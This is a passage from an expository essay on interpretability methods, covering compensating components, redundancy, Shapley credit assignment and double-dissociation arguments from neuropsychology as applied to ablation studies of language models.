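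Ahmad and colleagues call components with a negative $\gamma_r$ counterweights. Of the 81 later components they tested, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those were counterweights. They selected components whose weights promote or suppress words for truth and falsity, so the proportion may differ elsewhere in the network.

The straight line matters because a true backup, one that switches on only when the signal is lost, should stay flat over part of the range and then rise. Ahmad and colleagues fitted each line to three doses and used it to predict the results at two doses in between. The predictions explained 65% to 91% of the variation, depending on the model. A standard ablation could not have distinguished a counterweight from a backup, because it tests only one dose. That dose also varies between prompts, since replacing a value with zero or an average removes a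 different share of the signal on each one.

The evidence for a single mechanism is good but narrow, because most of it comes from one true-or-false task. Ahmad and colleagues also found the pattern in seven of the ten heads they could test in GPT-2 small, and all seven were counterweights. Rescaling explained at most 4.5% of the compensation they checked in the true-or-false task. Nobody has shown that the growing attention layer in McGrath and colleagues' model works the same way.

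Counterweights also complicate the neuropsychologists' assumption of subtractivity, that damage can take away from a system but cannot add to it. A counterweight is consistent with this assumption, because it has the same weights and processes its input in the same way after the damage. But its contribution changes from harmful to helpful when another component is removed. A researcher therefore cannot predict a damaged network's output by subtracting the missing component's contribution, even when the other components work as before.

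### Two pathways, either of which is enough

Compensation isn't the only reason for a null result. Two components may simply do the same job at the same time. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) calls this overdetermination, the presence of several causal pathways that are each sufficient for the behaviour, and illustrates it with a tiny network. The input $X$ is 0 or 1. Two components copy it, so $A = X$ and $B = X$. The output $Y$ is 1 if either component is 1:

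$$Y = A \lor B.$$

The network therefore always outputs $Y = X$. If a researcher ablates $A$ by setting it to 0, $B$ still produces the right answer, and vice versa. Ablating one component at a time therefore makes it seem that neither matters. The output fails only if the researcher ablates both at once.

The usual test of a circuit errs in the opposite direction. To test whether $A$ is a complete circuit, the researcher ablates everything else and checks whether the output is preserved. $A$ passes this test, but so do $B$ alone and $A$ and $B$ together. Preferring the smallest circuit doesn't decide between $A$ and $B$, because they are interchangeable. With this evidence alone, the researcher should report that either pathway is enough to produce the output.

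More informative interventions do separate the candidates. The table compares the real network with what each proposed circuit predicts.

| Intervention | Full network | Circuit with only A | Circuit with only B | Circuit with both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | X | X | X | X |
| Set A to 0 | X | 0 | X | X |
| Set A to 1 | 1 | 1 | X | 1 |
| Set B to 0 | X | X | 0 | X |
| Set B to 1 | 1 | X | 1 | 1 |

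Only the circuit with both components matches every row. Setting $A$ to 1 when the input is 0 is an interchange intervention, because $A$ would have that value on the other input. This changes the output to 1, so the circuit with only $B$ must be wrong.

Unlike ablation, this test also separates a redundant component from an irrelevant one. Suppose the network had a third component that copied $X$ but had no connection to the output. Setting it to 0 would change nothing, just as with $A$. Setting it to 1 would also change nothing, whereas setting $A$ to 1 changes the output whenever $X$ is 0. A researcher who wants to claim that a component doesn't matter should therefore both remove it and try to make it cause an error.

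In a large network, the researcher does not know in advance which interventions will separate the pathways, and different pathways may be redundant on different prompts. Ahmad and colleagues' results include a partial version of this problem. In three of their four models, two core neurons shared the true-or-false signal. Changing both affected more of the later components than changing either one. At low doses, the joint effect was also larger than the sum of the separate effects, because when only one neuron was changed, the other still supplied part of the signal.

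### Dividing the credit

If single ablations can miss redundant components, the obvious remedy is to ablate several at once. Zavaglia, Forkert and colleagues (2016), in *Technical considerations of a game-theoretical approach for lesion symptom mapping*, argue that, strictly speaking, researchers can infer what each brain region contributes only by considering every combination of intact and damaged regions. They summarise the results with the Shapley value, a game-theory formula for dividing a group's winnings among its members.

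Imagine that every component starts out ablated and the researcher restores them one at a time in a random order. Each component gets credit for the improvement that follows its own return. Its Shapley value is the average of this credit over all possible orders:

$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{n!}\sum_{R}\Big[v\big(S_i(R)\cup\{i\}\big) - v\big(S_i(R)\big)\Big].$$

Here $n$ is the number of components, $R$ is one of the $n!$ orders, $S_i(R)$ is the set of components restored before component $i$, and $v(S)$ is the performance when only the components in $S$ are intact.

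For the two-pathway network, let performance be the share of correct answers when $X = 1$. It is 0 with both components ablated and 1 in every other case. If $A$ returns first, performance rises from 0 to 1 and $A$ gets all the credit. If $B$ returns first, $A$ adds nothing. The average is

$$\phi_A = \tfrac{1}{2}(1 + 0) = \tfrac{1}{2},$$

and $B$ also gets one half. This is a clear improvement on single ablations, which gave both components zero.

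However, one number per component cannot describe how the components work together. The table gives the performance of three simple systems.

| System | Both intact | Only A | Only B | Neither | Shapley value of each |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either is enough | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | ½ |
| Both are necessary | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | ½ |
| The two must balance | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Two components that can replace each other get the same Shapley values as two that are both necessary. In the third system, losing either component alone ruins performance, yet both get zero. Similarly, silencing certain visual areas on one side of a cat's brain makes the cat ignore half of what it sees, but Zavaglia and colleagues cite work in which silencing both sides reversed the neglect. Researchers should therefore report the scores for the combinations as well as the Shapley values. They should also expect low values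 for components with many duplicates, because if ten components do the same job equally well, each gets only one tenth of the credit.

The calculation is also hard to carry out, because it needs a score for each of the $2^n$ combinations. Zavaglia and colleagues divided each hemisphere into eight regions, which gives 256 combinations, but they had only 77 patients with left-sided damage and 72 with right-sided damage. They predicted the missing scores with a statistical model trained on these patients, so the results depend partly on that model. A network researcher can run any combination directly, but the 144 attention heads in GPT-2 small have about $2 \times 10^{43}$ combinations, so the researcher has to sample the orders at random. About half of each head's value then comes from networks in which at least half of the other heads are missing. Such networks may barely produce text, and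 a head's contribution there may be poor evidence of what it does normally.

Looking for redundancy in small groups takes less computation. The 144 heads form 10,296 pairs, few enough to test them all, but testing pairs would miss a job that three heads can each do alone. The gap between direct and total effects helps narrow the search. If a head has a large direct effect but ablating it changes little, the researcher can look for later components whose contributions rise when it is ablated, and then ablate them together with the head. This works best near the end of the network. As Ahmad and colleagues point out, direct effects become less reliable further from the output, which may be why earlier studies found compensating components only in the late layers.

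## The double dissociation argument and its counterexamples

A patient may fail a task because of general damage, or pass it by relying on a backup mechanism. Neuropsychologists try to avoid both problems by looking for a double dissociation, in which one patient fails task 1 and passes task 2 while another does the reverse. Many have long treated this pattern as the best available evidence that two tasks depend on separate mechanisms. But modellers have produced the same pattern by damaging networks that have no separate mechanisms for the two tasks.

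### Teuber's argument

The psychologist Hans-Lukas Teuber set out the argument in a 1955 review. He started from the finding that damage to both temporal lobes makes it harder to tell visual patterns apart, and asked whether this part of the brain is specialised for vision. An obvious check is to test another sense, such as touch. If touch is unimpaired, the problem seems to be visual.

Teuber thought that this check was not enough, and Davies traces his doubt to Lashley's experiments on rats. Lashley had reported that destroying more than 15% of the cortex, anywhere, seriously disturbed a rat's habit of running a complex maze, while the habit of running a simpler maze survived the loss of up to 50%. The complex habit may just be easier to disrupt, so this result doesn't suggest that rats have separate brain systems for simple and complex mazes. Similarly, visual discrimination might be more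 vulnerable to temporal-lobe damage than touch is, even if the temporal lobes serve both.

Teuber's solution was to look for damage elsewhere that impairs touch and spares vision. If such damage exists, touch can't simply be harder to disrupt than vision. He called the combined pattern double dissociation and wrote that "conclusive proof" required it.

Cognitive neuropsychologists later dropped the condition that the two patients have damage in different places, because they wanted to identify components of the mind rather than regions of the brain. Their classic pair is Molaison and a patient known as K.F., who had suffered a severe head injury. When K.F. heard two digits, he could repeat only the first, yet he learned new material normally. When the neuropsychologist Tim Shallice heard about K.F. from his colleague Elizabeth Warrington, he called the case "theoretically impossible". In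 the leading model, information reaches long-term memory through short-term memory, so a patient with such poor short-term memory should not have been able to learn normally.

### What one shared resource can and cannot do

Lashley's mazes illustrate what Shallice called a resource artefact. Two tasks draw on the same resource, but one needs more of it, so damage affects that one first. The invented scores below show this for three tasks that depend on one resource.

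| Resource left | Reading common words | Reading rare words | Repeating sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% (healthy person) | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 60% (patient A) | 100 | 75 | 95 |
| 20% (patient B) | 50 | 25 | 5 |

In a hypothetical example, one system reads both common and rare words, but rare words need twice as much of the system's resource. After damage to this system, Patient A reads common words perfectly and misses a quarter of the rare ones, so a single dissociation can occur without separate systems. No amount of damage to this system could produce a patient who reads rare words better than common ones.

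The last two columns are more troublesome because two degrees of damage to one system produce what looks like a double dissociation. Patient A is better at repeating sentences than at reading rare words, and the reverse is true of patient B. Sentence repetition withstands moderate damage and then collapses, while rare-word reading declines steadily, so the two curves cross. Bullinaria (2005), in *Connectionist Neuropsychology*, notes that this pattern is rather easy to obtain by damaging neural networks.

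Shallice's answer was to compare the patients with each other on each task. Patient A does better than patient B on both tasks in the last two columns, which suggests that B simply has more damage. In a proper double dissociation, A must do better on one task and B on the other. A single shared resource can't produce this pattern if having more of it never makes performance worse, because the patient with more would do at least as well on every task.

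However, two shared resources can produce a double dissociation. Glymour (1994), in *On the Methods of Cognitive Neuropsychology*, imagines a system that names rectangles and ovals by passing both through an early module and then a late one. Ovals are harder for the early module to process, and rectangles are harder for the late one. Mild damage to the early module leaves the system able to name rectangles but not ovals, and mild damage to the late module does the reverse.

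The system shows a perfect double dissociation even though each shape needs both modules. Glymour concludes that a double dissociation supports the existence of at least two modules, but not the claim that either task needs only one of them. To infer more, researchers would need to know how heavily each task loads each module, and they rarely have independent evidence of that.

### A network that draws loops and spirals

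Glymour's system has two modules, but Ganis and Chater asked whether a double dissociation could arise in a fully distributed system, which has no separable parts to damage.

Earlier attempts had been open to an easy objection. In the late 1970s C. C. Wood trained a small network to remember two patterns that differed at only two units. Ablating one of these units damaged the memory of one pattern, and ablating the other damaged the memory of the other. Shallice replied that a real brain has millions of neurons and that no single one is likely to matter so much. He set two conditions for a relevant counterexample:

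- Before the damage, each neuron should have only a small influence on the output.
- Nobody should have picked the damaged neurons by a complex procedure that is designed to produce the dissociation and unlike anything that happens naturally.

Shallice thought it most unlikely that a properly distributed memory system could show a double dissociation under these conditions. Ganis and Chater (1991), in *Can Double Dissociation Uncover the Modularity of Cognitive Processes?*, designed a network to meet them. It computes a sequence of numbers by feeding its last two outputs back in:

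$$x(n+1) = \lambda\, x(n)\,\big(1 - x(n-1)\big).$$

The parameter $\lambda$ sets the strength of the feedback. Plotting each number against the one before it gives a spiral when $\lambda$ is below 2 and a closed loop when it is above 2. The network's two tasks are to draw a spiral, with $\lambda = 1.95$, and a loop, with $\lambda = 2.05$.

The reason for the change at 2 is that the sequence has a resting value, $x^* = 1 - 1/\lambda$, where it would stay forever if it started there. Let $u(n)$ be a small deviation from this value. Substituting $x(n) = x^* + u(n)$ into the equation and ignoring the tiny product of two deviations gives

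$$u(n+1) \approx u(n) - (\lambda - 1)\,u(n-1).$$

For $\lambda$ near 2, the deviation oscillates, and each step multiplies the size of the oscillation by $\sqrt{\lambda - 1}$, which is exactly 1 when $\lambda = 2$. At $\lambda = 1.95$ this factor is about 0.975, so the oscillation dies down and the points spiral in towards the resting value. At $\lambda = 2.05$ it is about 1.025, so the oscillation grows until the term that the approximation ignored limits its growth, and the points settle on a loop.

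A handful of units could compute this equation, but losing any of them would be catastrophic. Ganis and Chater therefore replaced each unit with a group of units whose average activity represents the original value, and each link with many links that connect every unit in one group to every unit in the next. Some of these links are excitatory (positive) and others inhibitory (negative). For instance, a unit might receive inputs of 0.2, −0.2, 0.4, −0.1, 0.4, −0.2, 0.3 and 0.2, which add up to 1. Losing an input of 0.2 would lower the total to 0.8, while losing one of −0.2 would raise it to 1.2. With many more links, losing any one of them would change the total much less.

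Damage to most of the link families has the same effect as multiplying $\lambda$ by some factor $\mu$. (The exception is one family where damage distorts the shapes slightly but doesn't move the boundary at 2.) Suppose damage removes more excitation than inhibition, and $\mu = 0.95$. For a loop, the effective feedback is then $2.05 \times 0.95 = 1.9475$. This is below 2, so the network draws a spiral instead.

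The opposite damage abolishes spirals. It must raise the network's effective feedback for spirals above 2, so $1.95\,\mu > 2$, or $\mu > 1.026$. A loss of inhibition that gives $\mu = 1.05$ is enough.

| Damage | Effective $\lambda$ on the spiral task | Effective $\lambda$ on the loop task | What the network can draw |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.95 | 2.05 | Both |
| Feedback × 0.95 | 1.8525 | 1.9475 | Spirals only |
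| Feedback × 1.05 | 2.0475 | 2.1525 | Loops only |

This is a complete double dissociation, and it passes Shallice's test of comparing the two damaged systems on each task. The shared-resource argument doesn't apply because feedback isn't a resource in the required sense. Strengthening feedback helps the network draw loops but eventually stops it from drawing spirals.

The network clearly meets Shallice's condition on the influence of single neurons, because each unit contributes little and takes part in both tasks. Ganis and Chater argue that it also meets the condition on selection, because any damage that changes the amount of feedback can produce a dissociation, including a chemical change or the loss of some nonspecific input from elsewhere. This is less certain, because a lesion that removes the same share of excitatory and inhibitory links lowers the total, so it tends to abolish loops.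 To abolish spirals, damage must fall more heavily on inhibition. That could happen naturally if inhibitory links lie close together or if a disease affects only them, and Ganis and Chater acknowledge that the anatomy makes a large difference. The example also depends on two tasks that lie on opposite sides of the boundary, both within 2.5% of it.

Ganis and Chater claim only a proof of possibility. One distributed system with a double dissociation doesn't show that a large and biologically plausible class of systems behaves this way. They also suggest a test. Their network has only one value of $\lambda$ at a time, so it can't draw a loop and a spiral simultaneously. If people can perform two tasks at once, a system like this one probably doesn't underlie both. But being unable to perform them at once doesn't show that such a system does underlie both, since nobody can draw a loop and a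 spiral with the same hand at the same time, however the mind is organised.

A companion paper, *Double Dissociation and Isolable Cognitive Processes*, reports the converse problem in a simple electrical system that had modules. Systematic damage to the system produced double dissociations, but these typically did not reveal the modules.

### A reading network with two pathways

The loops and spirals are very different from anything a patient does. *Double Dissociation Without Modularity* (Plaut, 1995) made a similar point with a network that reads words. Plaut and Shallice (1993) had developed such networks in *Deep dyslexia* to imitate a reading disorder in which people make errors of meaning, such as reading "forest" as "tree".

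Some patients with reading disorders have more trouble with abstract words such as "role", and others with concrete words such as "rope". Patient P.W. read 67% of concrete words correctly but only 13% of abstract ones, while patient C.A.V. read 36% of concrete words and 55% of abstract ones. Researchers would usually infer that the brain has separate modules for the two kinds of word.

Plaut's network has no such modules. It learned 40 words and uses all of its connections for each one. A forward pathway runs from the letters through a layer of hidden units to 98 semantic features and produces a rough version of the word's meaning. A second set of connections runs from the semantic features to a group of "clean-up" units and back, and gradually corrects the rough version. Concrete words have more semantic features than abstract ones, and these features tend to occur together, so the network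 learns to correct the meanings of concrete words especially well.

When Plaut removed 20% of the connections from the letters to the hidden units, the network became much worse at reading abstract words, but concrete words were less affected. The damage made the rough meanings less accurate, and the clean-up units could correct more of the concrete words. When he instead removed 70% of the connections from the semantic features to the clean-up units, the network's reading of concrete words declined more, because it had relied more on that correction.

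This is essentially Glymour's system with words in place of shapes. Bullinaria accepts the result but thinks the disagreement is mostly about the word "module". The two sets of connections do different jobs, and the two kinds of word depend on them to different degrees. A researcher would be right to conclude that the network has two functionally different parts, but wrong to label one "abstract words" and the other "concrete words".

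In *Double Dissociations Emerge in a Flat Attractor Network*, Malharin, Mancini and Magnuson (2024) removed the hidden and clean-up units, so that letters connected directly to semantic features, which also connected to one another. They trained ten networks on 60 concrete and 20 abstract words, made ten copies of each network, and deleted between 10% and 80% of the connections at random. Deleting connections from the letters usually hurt abstract words more, but at every level of damage some copies had more trouble with concrete words, so damage to a single set of connections produced both patterns. Damage to the connections among semantic features caused problems almost only with concrete words.

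Malharin and colleagues counted any difference between the two kinds of word as a dissociation, even when the network had become worse at both. Their double dissociation is therefore much weaker than the one between Molaison and K.F. In such a small network, some of the differences may also depend on which few connections a copy happened to lose.

*How Much Can We Learn from Double Dissociations?* (Chater, 2003) gives an everyday version of the argument. One athlete gets blisters from practising the javelin too much, and another from practising the shot put. The javelin thrower can still put the shot, because it presses on a different part of the hand, and the shot-putter can still throw the javelin. Researchers who could see only the flying javelins and shots might infer that the two events use separate motor systems. In fact both events use nearly the whole body, and the dissociation arises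 because the blisters are on different patches of skin.

In another of Chater's examples, the two tasks use each part to the same extent. A healthy person stands and uses the right hand both to write on a blackboard and to pick fruit. With an injured right hand, the same person can't write but can pick fruit with the left. With injured legs, the person can write from a chair but can't reach the fruit. The double dissociation shows which part each task has a backup for. Self-repair raises the same possibility in language models. If a model has a spare for one head on task 1 and a spare for another head on task 2, ablating each head in turn could produce a double dissociation even though both tasks normally use both heads.

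### Reversed association

Dunn and Kirsner (1988), in *Discovering Functionally Independent Mental Processes*, argued that researchers should replace double dissociation with a stricter test called reversed association, which they defined as any relation between two tasks that is not monotonic. In a monotonic relation, as scores on one task rise, scores on the other either always rise or always fall.

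A simple cross-over between two conditions does not meet this standard. Henson (2011), in *How to discover modules in mind and brain*, shows that one process can produce a cross-over if one score rises with the process and the other falls. A reversed association needs at least three conditions. Imagine a plot with the score on task 1 along the horizontal axis and the score on task 2 along the vertical axis. It contains three points, which could be three patients or three ablations:

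- P, with 30 on task 1 and 40 on task 2
- Q, with 60 on task 1 and 70 on task 2
- R, with 80 on task 1 and 50 on task 2

A line through the points climbs from P to Q and then drops to R. Suppose that a single process drives both tasks, and that each score either always rises or always falls as the process gets stronger. Q's score on task 1 lies between those of P and R, so the strength of the process in Q must also lie between its strengths in P and R. Q's score on task 2 should then lie between the other two as well. But it is the highest, so one such process can't explain the plot.

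The two reading patients pass this test if the third point is healthy readers, who should score close to 100% on both kinds of word. C.A.V. scores between P.W. and the healthy readers on abstract words but below both on concrete words. A single process of the kind just described therefore can't account for all three. Plaut's network can, because damage can affect its two pathways separately. A reversed association is evidence about how many processes there are, but not about whether both tasks use all of them.

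Even the conclusion about the number of processes depends on an assumption about how scores relate to processes. In *Beyond Existence*, Kadlec and van Rooij (2003) compared seven models with one or two processes to see which ones a reversed association rules out. If a score can rise and then fall as a process gets stronger, a reversed association rules out none of the seven.

Ganis and Chater's network shows how this can happen. If damage cuts the feedback to 0.4 of its normal strength, the effective $\lambda$ is 0.78 on the spiral task and 0.82 on the loop task. The output then shrinks steadily to zero, and the network can draw neither shape. This damage lowers both scores relative to the intact network, but moving from one milder kind of damage to another raises one score and lowers the other. Together these results form a reversed association, although only one parameter has changed. Drawing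 spirals needs feedback that is neither too weak nor too strong, which violates the assumption.

When both scores do depend monotonically on the processes, a reversed association rules out a single process. Dunn and Kirsner had also claimed that it shows the two processes to be independent of each other. Kadlec and van Rooij refuted this with a counterexample. Let $p$ be the strength of one process, and let the strength of the other be $q = -p^2$, so that $p$ completely determines it. Task 1 benefits equally from both:

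$$t_1 = p + q = p - p^2.$$

Suppose task 2 depends on $p$ alone, so $t_2 = p$. As $p$ goes from 0.2 to 0.5 to 0.8, the score on task 2 rises steadily, while the score on task 1 goes from 0.16 to 0.25 and back to 0.16. The two tasks show a reversed association even though their underlying processes are not independent.

To infer independence, researchers would also have to assume that both processes affect both tasks in the same direction and that, if one process depends on the other, the two rise together. Kadlec and van Rooij point out that under such strict assumptions, an ordinary cross-over is already enough to reject a single process. The stronger test is therefore most useful when researchers are willing to assume that each score changes in one direction but don't know which.

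### Counterexamples as rival explanations

Davies thinks the critics have refuted a rule that neuropsychologists never needed, namely that a double dissociation logically implies separate modules. One network that produces a double dissociation without modules is enough to refute that rule. But Davies holds that the inference was always to the best explanation, so a counterexample only adds a rival explanation that researchers have to weigh against the others.

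This reading has good historical support. The psychologist Lawrence Weiskrantz wrote as early as 1968 that double dissociation was logically insufficient for the conclusion. But Teuber did speak of proof, and Shallice complained in 1988 that researchers had begun to treat explanations in terms of separate subsystems almost as if they followed logically. Davies's defence is a better description of how the method should work than of how everyone used it.

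Bayes' theorem makes the weighing explicit. Let $D$ be the double dissociation, $T_1$ the theory that one system performs both tasks, and $T_2$ the theory that there are two systems. Then

$$\frac{P(T_2 \mid D)}{P(T_1 \mid D)} = \frac{P(D \mid T_2)}{P(D \mid T_1)} \times \frac{P(T_2)}{P(T_1)}.$$

The last fraction compares the theories' probabilities before the new evidence, and the fraction before it measures how much the evidence changes that ratio. A network like Ganis and Chater's shows that $P(D \mid T_1)$ is greater than zero, but this probability can still be very small.

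Davies takes an estimate from an experiment by Kim Plunkett and S. Bandelow. They trained a single network to form the plurals of nouns and the past tenses of verbs. They then damaged it in 13,720 different ways, each time removing a random 1% of its connections. In 126 cases the network kept at least 95% of its normal performance on regular verbs (such as "walk") and fell to 50% or less on irregular ones (such as "go"). In one case it did the reverse. The chance that two randomly chosen cases form a double dissociation is therefore

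$$2 \times \frac{126}{13{,}720} \times \frac{1}{13{,}720} \approx 1.3 \text{ in a million}.$$

If separate systems make the pattern even slightly more likely than that, finding it is evidence for separate systems. But the calculation assumes that researchers pick two cases at random, and neuropsychologists often publish a patient because the pattern is striking. Anyone who searched all 13,720 cases would find the pair. *Why Double Dissociations Don't Mean Much* describes such dissociations in a single-route network as the expected tails of a bell curve. So the strength of the evidence depends on how many patients or ablations the researchers examined before they found their two examples. The imbalance between the two dissociations is also informative, because Plunkett and Bandelow suggest that we should not expect damage to two separate routes to produce one a hundred times as often as the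 other.

Bullinaria's simulations give another reason to expect few double dissociations from one distributed system. In small networks, random damage produced dissociations in either direction because single units mattered too much. Larger networks dissociated in only one direction, losing irregular items before regular ones and rare items before frequent ones. Bullinaria warns that avoiding these small-network artefacts can take tens or even hundreds of times as many hidden units as the task requires.

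The exception was when irregular items were about 30 times as frequent as regular ones, so that the advantages of frequency and regularity nearly cancelled out. Choosing suitably whether to remove units or connections, and how many, then produced a true cross-over. This needs a careful balance, but languages may have it, since irregular words tend to survive only if people use them often.

Information about the location of damage can strengthen the argument, which gives Teuber's original definition an advantage over the later one. Davies illustrates this with a cartoon brain that has only two locations. Suppose that a double dissociation has a probability of 0.001 if one system performs both tasks. If there are two systems, they may be spread over the whole brain, in which case the probability is still 0.001, or each may have its own location. With separate locations, the probability is 0.1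 for two patients with damage in different places and zero for two with damage in the same place. If all these possibilities are equally likely, the average under the theory of two systems is

$$\frac{0.001 + 0.001 + 0.1 + 0}{4} = 0.0255,$$

which is 25.5 times the probability under one system. Once researchers know that the damage is in different places, the ratio rises to 50.5. The increase depends on the assumption that each system has the same location in both patients. If the locations were just as likely to be swapped, the ratio would stay at 25.5.

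These invented figures show how a double dissociation can be good evidence and still not settle a question. If earlier findings favoured a single system by 100 to 1, a ratio of 25.5 would reduce the odds to about 4 to 1, still favouring a single system.

Researchers who study artificial networks can estimate these probabilities by experiment. They can damage many copies of a single-route network and count how often two copies form a double dissociation. For the rival theory, Davies suggests doing the same with a network that has one route trained only on regular verbs and another trained only on irregular ones. The comparison is informative only to the extent that these reference networks resemble the one under study, and a large language model may resemble neither.

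## Dissociation tests on language models

To run the double dissociation test on a language model, a researcher ablates two sets of components, one at a time, and measures performance on the same two tasks after each ablation. Published studies often run similar tests instead. Some count the components that two tasks share, and others check whether a damaged model makes the same mistakes as people with aphasia. Such results can be informative, but they can rarely substitute for a double dissociation.

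### Circuits for grammar and for reasoning

The areas of the human brain that respond to well-formed sentences respond much less to arithmetic, music or computer code. In 2024 Kyle Mahowald and colleagues drew on this finding to distinguish two kinds of competence in language models. Formal competence means following the rules and patterns of language, including grammar and word choice. Functional competence means using language for tasks that also require reasoning, knowledge of the world or an understanding of the situation. They suggested that models might improve at functional tasks if the two kinds of competence were as separate in models as they are in the brain.

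*Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle, 2025) tested whether training had already produced this separation in five models with two to eight billion parameters. The formal tasks were making a verb agree with its subject, choosing "he" or "she", choosing "never" or "ever", naming a category ("Roses are a type of") and forming the plural of an invented word. The functional tasks were working out who received an object, tracking which object is in which box, recalling an object's colour, giving a year later than the one mentioned, and naming a country's capital.

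For each task, they estimated how strongly every connection between components affects the answer, and kept the strongest connections until the resulting circuit had a faithfulness of at least 85%. They defined faithfulness as

$$F = \frac{m_C - m_\emptyset}{m - m_\emptyset}.$$

Here $m$ is the full model's performance on normal prompts, and $m_\emptyset$ is its performance on corrupted ones, such as "The key on the cabinet" instead of "The keys on the cabinet". $m_C$ is its performance when the circuit runs on the normal prompt and everything outside the circuit is set to its activations from the corrupted prompt.

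They then measured the overlap between two circuits by dividing the number of connections they share by the number that appear in at least one of them.

The median overlap was 0.15 between two formal tasks, 0.11 between two functional tasks, and 0.11 between a formal and a functional task. If two circuits are the same size, an overlap of 0.11 means that each shares about a fifth of its connections with the other. Differences in size lower the overlap. On average, the circuit for verb agreement had 0.71% of a model's connections and the circuit for object colours had 3%, so their overlap could hardly exceed 0.24 even if the larger circuit contained the smaller one.

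These numbers give little support to a separate grammar network. In people, the same language areas handle both grammar and word meaning, so if models were organized similarly, their circuits for formal tasks should overlap heavily. Instead, the larger overlaps were between circuits for tasks with similar content. The circuits for naming a country's capital and naming a capital's country had an overlap of 0.43, and those for the three tasks about people and objects in a scene had an average overlap of 0.27.

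Hanna and colleagues also considered whether functional tasks overlap with formal ones only because the prompts are in English. They found circuits for bare arithmetic ("25 + 3 =") and for repeating random tokens, which still had an average overlap of 0.09 with the formal tasks. Every feed-forward layer appeared in every circuit, but excluding the connections common to all circuits lowered the median overlap only from 0.11 to 0.10.

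A different measure, cross-task faithfulness, gave a more positive result. It is the faithfulness of one task's circuit when the model performs another task. The median was 0.11 between formal tasks and 0.14 between functional tasks. Between formal and functional tasks, it was only 0.01 in one direction and 0.05 in the other. When Hanna and colleagues grouped tasks by which circuits could perform them, the formal tasks formed a separate cluster. The grouping was clearer when they built circuits from whole components or single neurons instead of connections.

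The separation is weak, though. A typical formal circuit recovers only about a tenth of the model's performance on another formal task, compared with at least 85% on its own task. Hanna and colleagues prefer this measure to circuit overlap because it weights important connections more heavily. They acknowledge that a circuit can score well partly by leaving out components that work against the right answer, and that a threshold other than 85% might change the results.

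Cross-task faithfulness also measures whether a circuit is sufficient for another task, while a double dissociation shows which tasks fail when a circuit is damaged. Two circuits could share nine tenths of their connections, with each having a few essential connections that the other lacks. Neither circuit could perform the other's task, so their cross-task faithfulness would be close to zero. Yet ablating either circuit would probably ruin both tasks. The cluster of formal tasks is therefore a reason to run the ablations, but we can't predict their outcome from it.

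### Separate subspaces in shared neurons

Overlap can mislead in the other direction too, because two tasks may use the same neurons for different purposes. Suppose task 1 depends on a quantity $a$ and task 2 on a quantity $b$, and two neurons have the activations

$$n_1 = a + b, \qquad n_2 = a - b.$$

Ablating either neuron disturbs both tasks. Half the sum of the activations is $a$, and half their difference is $b$. Setting the neurons to $b$ and $-b$ therefore removes $a$ alone, which disrupts task 1 and leaves the information for task 2 intact. Removing $b$ alone does the reverse. The network has a clean double dissociation, but ablating single neurons cannot reveal it.

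Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, developed a method for finding such combinations. They multiply a layer's activations $h$ by a matrix $Q$ and divide the result into three blocks:

$$Qh = [\,z_A,\; z_B,\; z_{\text{res}}\,].$$

They train $Q$ so that a simple readout can perform task A from $z_A$ alone and task B from $z_B$ alone, while $z_{\text{res}}$ holds whatever is left. To ablate a block, they set it to zero, convert the activations back with $Q^{-1}$ and run the rest of the network. In the strictest version, $Q$ may only reorder the neurons, so each block is a set of neurons. A looser version allows rotations, as in the example above, and the loosest also allows limited stretching and shearing.

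They score the outcome with a double dissociation index:

$$\text{DDI} = \max\Big(\min\big(\Delta_1^{\text{sel}}, \Delta_2^{\text{sel}}\big) - \max\big(\Delta_1^{\text{col}}, \Delta_2^{\text{col}}\big),\; 0\Big).$$

Here $\Delta_i^{\text{sel}}$ is the drop in accuracy on task $i$ after ablating its own block, and $\Delta_i^{\text{col}}$ is the collateral drop after ablating the other task's block. Suppose ablating block A lowers accuracy by 40 percentage points on task 1 and 5 on task 2, while ablating block B lowers it by 30 on task 2 and 10 on task 1. The index subtracts the larger collateral drop from the smaller intended drop, which gives $0.30 - 0.10 = 0.20$. A large single dissociation therefore can't produce a high score.

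Saha and colleagues applied the index to small recurrent networks, which process input step by step and carry a state from each step to the next. Each network had 256 neurons and had learned 11 tasks. Two of these tasks, responding in the direction opposite to a stimulus and reporting which of two stimuli is stronger, had nothing obvious in common. The networks came in two kinds, which differed in the nonlinear function their neurons apply.

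| Blocks consist of | Index, softplus networks | Index, tanh networks |
|---|---|---|
| Separate sets of neurons | 0.59 | 0.00 |
| Subspaces found by rotation | 0.73 | 0.37 |
| Subspaces found by a general linear map | 0.70 | 0.47 |

In the softplus networks, most neurons specialise in one of the two tasks, so ablating sets of neurons is enough to dissociate the tasks. In the tanh networks, most neurons take part in both. The lower right of the table shows that the tanh networks also have modular structure, though not at the level of neurons, whereas earlier researchers had concluded that they lack it altogether.

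Saha and colleagues have good evidence that a flexible $Q$ cannot create a dissociation in just any network. When two tasks shared a computation, such as comparing two stimuli with and without a delay, the index never rose above about 0.05, whatever settings they used. They also trained ten networks to judge either the motion or the colour of a stimulus. In these networks, the learned maps had an average index of 0.26, compared with 0.0009 for random maps with the same amount of stretching and 0.01 for maps trained on shuffled answers.

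However, the index isn't comparable between tasks. The motion and colour judgements have two possible answers, and the intact networks got about 87% of them right. A network that had lost the ability altogether would still get 50% right by guessing, so the index could barely exceed 0.37, and 0.26 is most of what was possible. In the networks with 11 tasks, a response counts as correct if it lies within 36 degrees of the target, so random responses would be right only 20% of the time and accuracy has much more room to fall.

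In their experiments on language models, Saha and colleagues measured how well subspaces retrieve similar sentences, although their abstract describes syntax and semantics as dissociating under ablation. They trained one subspace to place sentences with the same grammatical template close together, and another to do the same for paraphrases. They then calculated how much better the syntactic subspace was than the semantic one at finding sentences with matching grammar, as a share of the syntactic subspace's accuracy. In one model, this advantage rose from 0.33 with sets of neurons to 0.94 with a general linear map. The semantic subspace's advantage at finding paraphrases rose from 0.16 to 0.66.

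So grammar and meaning are present in separable form, which is the weakest claim on the ladder. The motion and colour networks show why this may not be enough to support a stronger one. A single direction in their activations predicted the strength of the motion well ($R^2 = 0.77$), but removing it changed accuracy by less than half a percentage point. Saha and colleagues say the next step for language models is to test how ablation affects behaviour.

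### Do lesioned models have aphasia?

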